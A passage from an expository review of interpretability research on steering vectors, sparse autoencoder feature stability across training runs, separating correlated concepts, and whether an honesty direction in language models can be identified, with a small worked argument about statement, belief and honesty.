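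Joshi and colleagues learned an English-to-French steering vector from words for occupations. It also worked on words for household objects, and did better there than vectors from ordinary sparse autoencoders. They measured success by how closely the steered activation resembled the real French one, not by what the model wrote.

The theory assumes that the researcher knows how many concepts vary, but nobody knows this for real text. When Joshi and colleagues allowed more scores than there were varying concepts, the scores matched the concepts substantially less well, yet steering became more accurate. The method also doesn't label the vectors. To find the one for gender in a set of biographies, the researchers picked the score that correlated best with gender labels. Someone looking for an honesty vector would have to do the same with honesty labels, and any flaw in those labels could lead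 to the wrong vector.

### Structure over time

The order of a text can help tell concepts apart, because concepts that mix together at one point may follow different earlier ones. In American legal text, for example, "appeals" tends to come before "affirmed". *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses such patterns to separate concepts without labels.

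The method assumes that each concept's strength at a token is a weighted sum of the strengths of concepts at earlier tokens and other concepts at the same token, plus independent noise. The earlier concepts must also influence the later ones in sufficiently varied ways, and the network of influences must be sparse. A concept breaks the sparsity condition if one of its neighbours is linked to all of the concept's other neighbours. If all the conditions hold, the method identifies the concepts up to reordering and scaling. It models the noise with a heavy-tailed distribution for the same reason that varimax needs heavy-tailed factors.

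On artificial data with up to 1,024 dimensions, the recovered concepts correlated with the true ones at about 0.9. An earlier method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small open model, the method found the link from "appeals" to "affirmed", but the rest can't be checked against a list of true concepts because none exists. The researchers also acknowledge that language models aren't linear inside.

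This approach looks less promising for honesty. Honesty and caution often both last for a whole reply, so their timing may not distinguish them. If caution is also linked to everything that honesty is linked to, the sparsity condition fails.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

Most researchers who look for concepts without labels use ordinary sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. Training starts from random weights, so researchers can easily test whether the dictionary is unique by training again from different weights and comparing the results.

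In theory, sparsity can be enough to single out one direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) applies a theorem from signal processing to autoencoders that use at most *k* features at a time. Suppose two autoencoders reconstruct the same activations perfectly, and in each one's dictionary of features, no two different combinations of *k* features give the same activation. With enough varied examples, the two dictionaries must then be the same except for the order and scale of their features.

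For a dictionary of *d* features, the theorem guarantees this with a suitable set of

*k* × (number of ways to choose *k* features from *d*)²

examples. For their artificial test, with *d* = 16 and *k* = 3, that is 3 × 560², or 940,800. They used only 50,000 and still recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.97, so the theorem asks for more than is necessary. But for a dictionary of 16,384 features with 64 in use, the formula gives more than 10³⁶⁰ examples, so the theorem can't guarantee uniqueness for any real training run.

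The results for real language models vary a lot, partly because researchers count matches differently:

| Study | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Features shared by two runs | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | Features shared by two runs | 42% |
| Song, Muhamed and colleagues | A language model | Average cosine between matched features | 0.80 |
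| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Features that reappear in at least 95% of runs | 52% |

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in another run. Runs with larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features. Even with nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of a run's features appeared in no other run, and many of these were clearly interpretable. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the model's features.

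In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, varying only the starting weights. About 10 percent of features reappeared in at most 5 percent of the other runs. More training reduced this share, but it levelled off at about 8 percent. The unstable features mostly responded to word fragments and punctuation, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. Stable features more often responded to phrases and broader meanings, which is mildly encouraging for a trait like honesty.

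Rotation may explain much of the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Nearly every run recovered the 80, but the features in the plane were recovered only about a quarter of the time because each run divided up the plane differently. In GPT-2, the unstable features from one run also spanned nearly the same space as those from another. Some overlap isn't surprising, though, because that space had an effective dimension about 60 percent of the activation space's. The researchers don't claim that rotation accounts for every unstable feature.

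Stability does at least distinguish a trained model from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable. Automatic descriptions of the random model's features could still score well, so a convincing description is weaker evidence than stability.

Researchers can also make runs agree by adding a preference, such as one for small weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) did this in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* by penalising large weights. In Pythia-70M, the share of working features common to three runs rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. A language model judged steering successful in 13.0 percent of trials, up from 6.3 percent. However, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features working in the model used for steering, and the researchers suspect that a smaller dictionary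 would have had much the same effect. As with varimax, runs that agree because they share a preference haven't necessarily found the true features.

### Separating concepts that occur together

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested several methods on concepts they controlled, using activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated about 380,000 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject matter, and varied how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together.

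Labelled probes matched the concepts best until the correlation reached about 0.9, although their scores started to fall above 0.5. Sparse shift autoencoders scored lower, but their scores stayed steady at every level of correlation. In all the autoencoders, most features responded to a single concept, but each concept was spread over about ten features. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders identify the concepts only up to linear mixing, not up to reordering and scaling alone.

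They then steered with the feature that best matched each concept and used probes at the final layer to measure the effect on all the concepts. Selectivity was

size of the effect on the target ÷ total size of the effects on other concepts

Features that seemed to respond to one concept changed several when the researchers steered with them. In their main comparison, average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across autoencoders, models and levels of correlation, and from 0.29 to 0.50 for sparse shift autoencoders. A selectivity of 0.50 means that the effects on other concepts add up to twice the effect on the target. That total covers seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" and "news", so each one typically moves much less than the target.

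Steering with two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the side effects weren't due to the features interfering with each other. If one vector raises honesty by 2 and caution by 1, and another raises caution by 3, using both raises honesty by 2 and caution by 4. That is exactly the sum of their effects, even though the first vector isn't a pure honesty vector.

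These sentences are much simpler than ordinary text, and the steering used only the single best-matching feature. Steering with a mean difference might be more selective. But the experiment shows that researchers can't tell from a feature's correlations with concepts whether steering with it will be selective. They have to steer with it and measure the other concepts too.

### What an intervention can support

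Joshi, Mueller and colleagues sort claims about a model's internals using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case). Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself support a claim on a higher one. Their main example is refusal, and the table applies the same scheme to honesty.

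| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do scores on the direction differ between lies and honest replies? | The difference can be read from the activations | Whether the model uses it |
| Intervention | Does adding the vector make lies rarer on the tested prompts? | The vector gives some control over lying | Whether other vectors do the same, and whether the model normally works this way |
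| Counterfactual | Would this particular lie have been an honest reply if the activation had been different? | The change would have prevented this lie | Whether the same holds for other lies |

On this view, a successful steering experiment identifies a "control handle". The claim that the model represents honesty is stronger, because it implies that an internal variable for honesty normally helps produce the reply. The steering vector could instead combine several concepts or push the model in a way that never happens without steering. To support the stronger claim, the researchers recommend checking that the vector works on new kinds of text, that its effect is specific, and that it combines as expected with the model's other computations.

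Evidence for a stronger causal claim about a steering vector doesn't show that the vector is unique, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues treat as a separate requirement. Even if steering with one vector would have prevented a particular lie, a different vector might have prevented it too.

A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that about half could be read as going beyond the evidence. This assessment was based on verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use only out of habit, so the figure measures loose wording more than false conclusions.

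Some researchers reply that a method only has to work on well-chosen practical tasks. That is reasonable if the goal is to control a model in situations like those already tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues answer that success on a task is weak evidence that the method will work in new situations, unless it rules out explanations of the success that would not hold there. For example, a vector that lowers the rate of lying by making the model more cautious might not stop a confident lie.

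### Could honesty meet these conditions?

Honest text also tends to be more accurate, more measured in tone and more cautious. A sparse shift autoencoder may still identify an honesty direction despite these correlations, as long as honesty and caution each change without the other in some pairs. Researchers can write confident truths and cautious lies fairly easily. Separating honesty from accuracy is harder because it requires examples of sincere mistakes and of lies that happen to be true, and researchers have to know what the model believes.

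There is also a logical obstacle. A speaker is honest, in the narrow sense, if the statement matches the belief, so honesty can't change unless the statement or the belief changes. For a yes-or-no question, let *s* be 1 if the speaker says yes and −1 if the speaker says no, and let *b* record the belief in the same way. Then

*h* = *s* × *b*

is 1 for an honest answer and −1 for a lie. Two answers can differ in *s* and *h*, in *b* and *h*, or in *s* and *b*, but never in *h* alone. So no pair of answers can differ only in honesty.

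Sparse shift autoencoders don't need such pairs, and their condition about which concepts change together holds here, because pairs that leave one of statement (*s*), belief (*b*) and honesty (*h*) unchanged change the other two. But their condition on the sizes of changes fails, because every change is either 2 or −2. Suppose the model has a vector for each concept, so that describing a pair always takes two changes. Now replace those vectors with their sums, *s* + *b*, *s* + *h* and *b* + *h*. If all combinations of changes are equally common, half the pairs now need only one change and the rest still need two. The average falls from 2 to 1.5, so minimizing the number of changes would favor the sums over the original vectors, and two of the three sums mix honesty with another concept.

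Degrees of confidence would make the sizes continuous, but if *s* and *b* can take any value, changing both almost never leaves their product exactly the same. Hardly any pairs would then vary the statement and the belief while keeping honesty fixed, and researchers would need honesty scores to select them.

The solution is much simpler with labels. Researchers can use equal numbers of all four combinations of statement and belief, so that *s* and *b* each average 0 among both the honest answers and the lies. Subtracting one group's average activation from the other's then cancels the statement and the belief and leaves only the vector for *h*, if the model has one. Researchers would have to balance caution, tone and any other accompanying trait in the same way.
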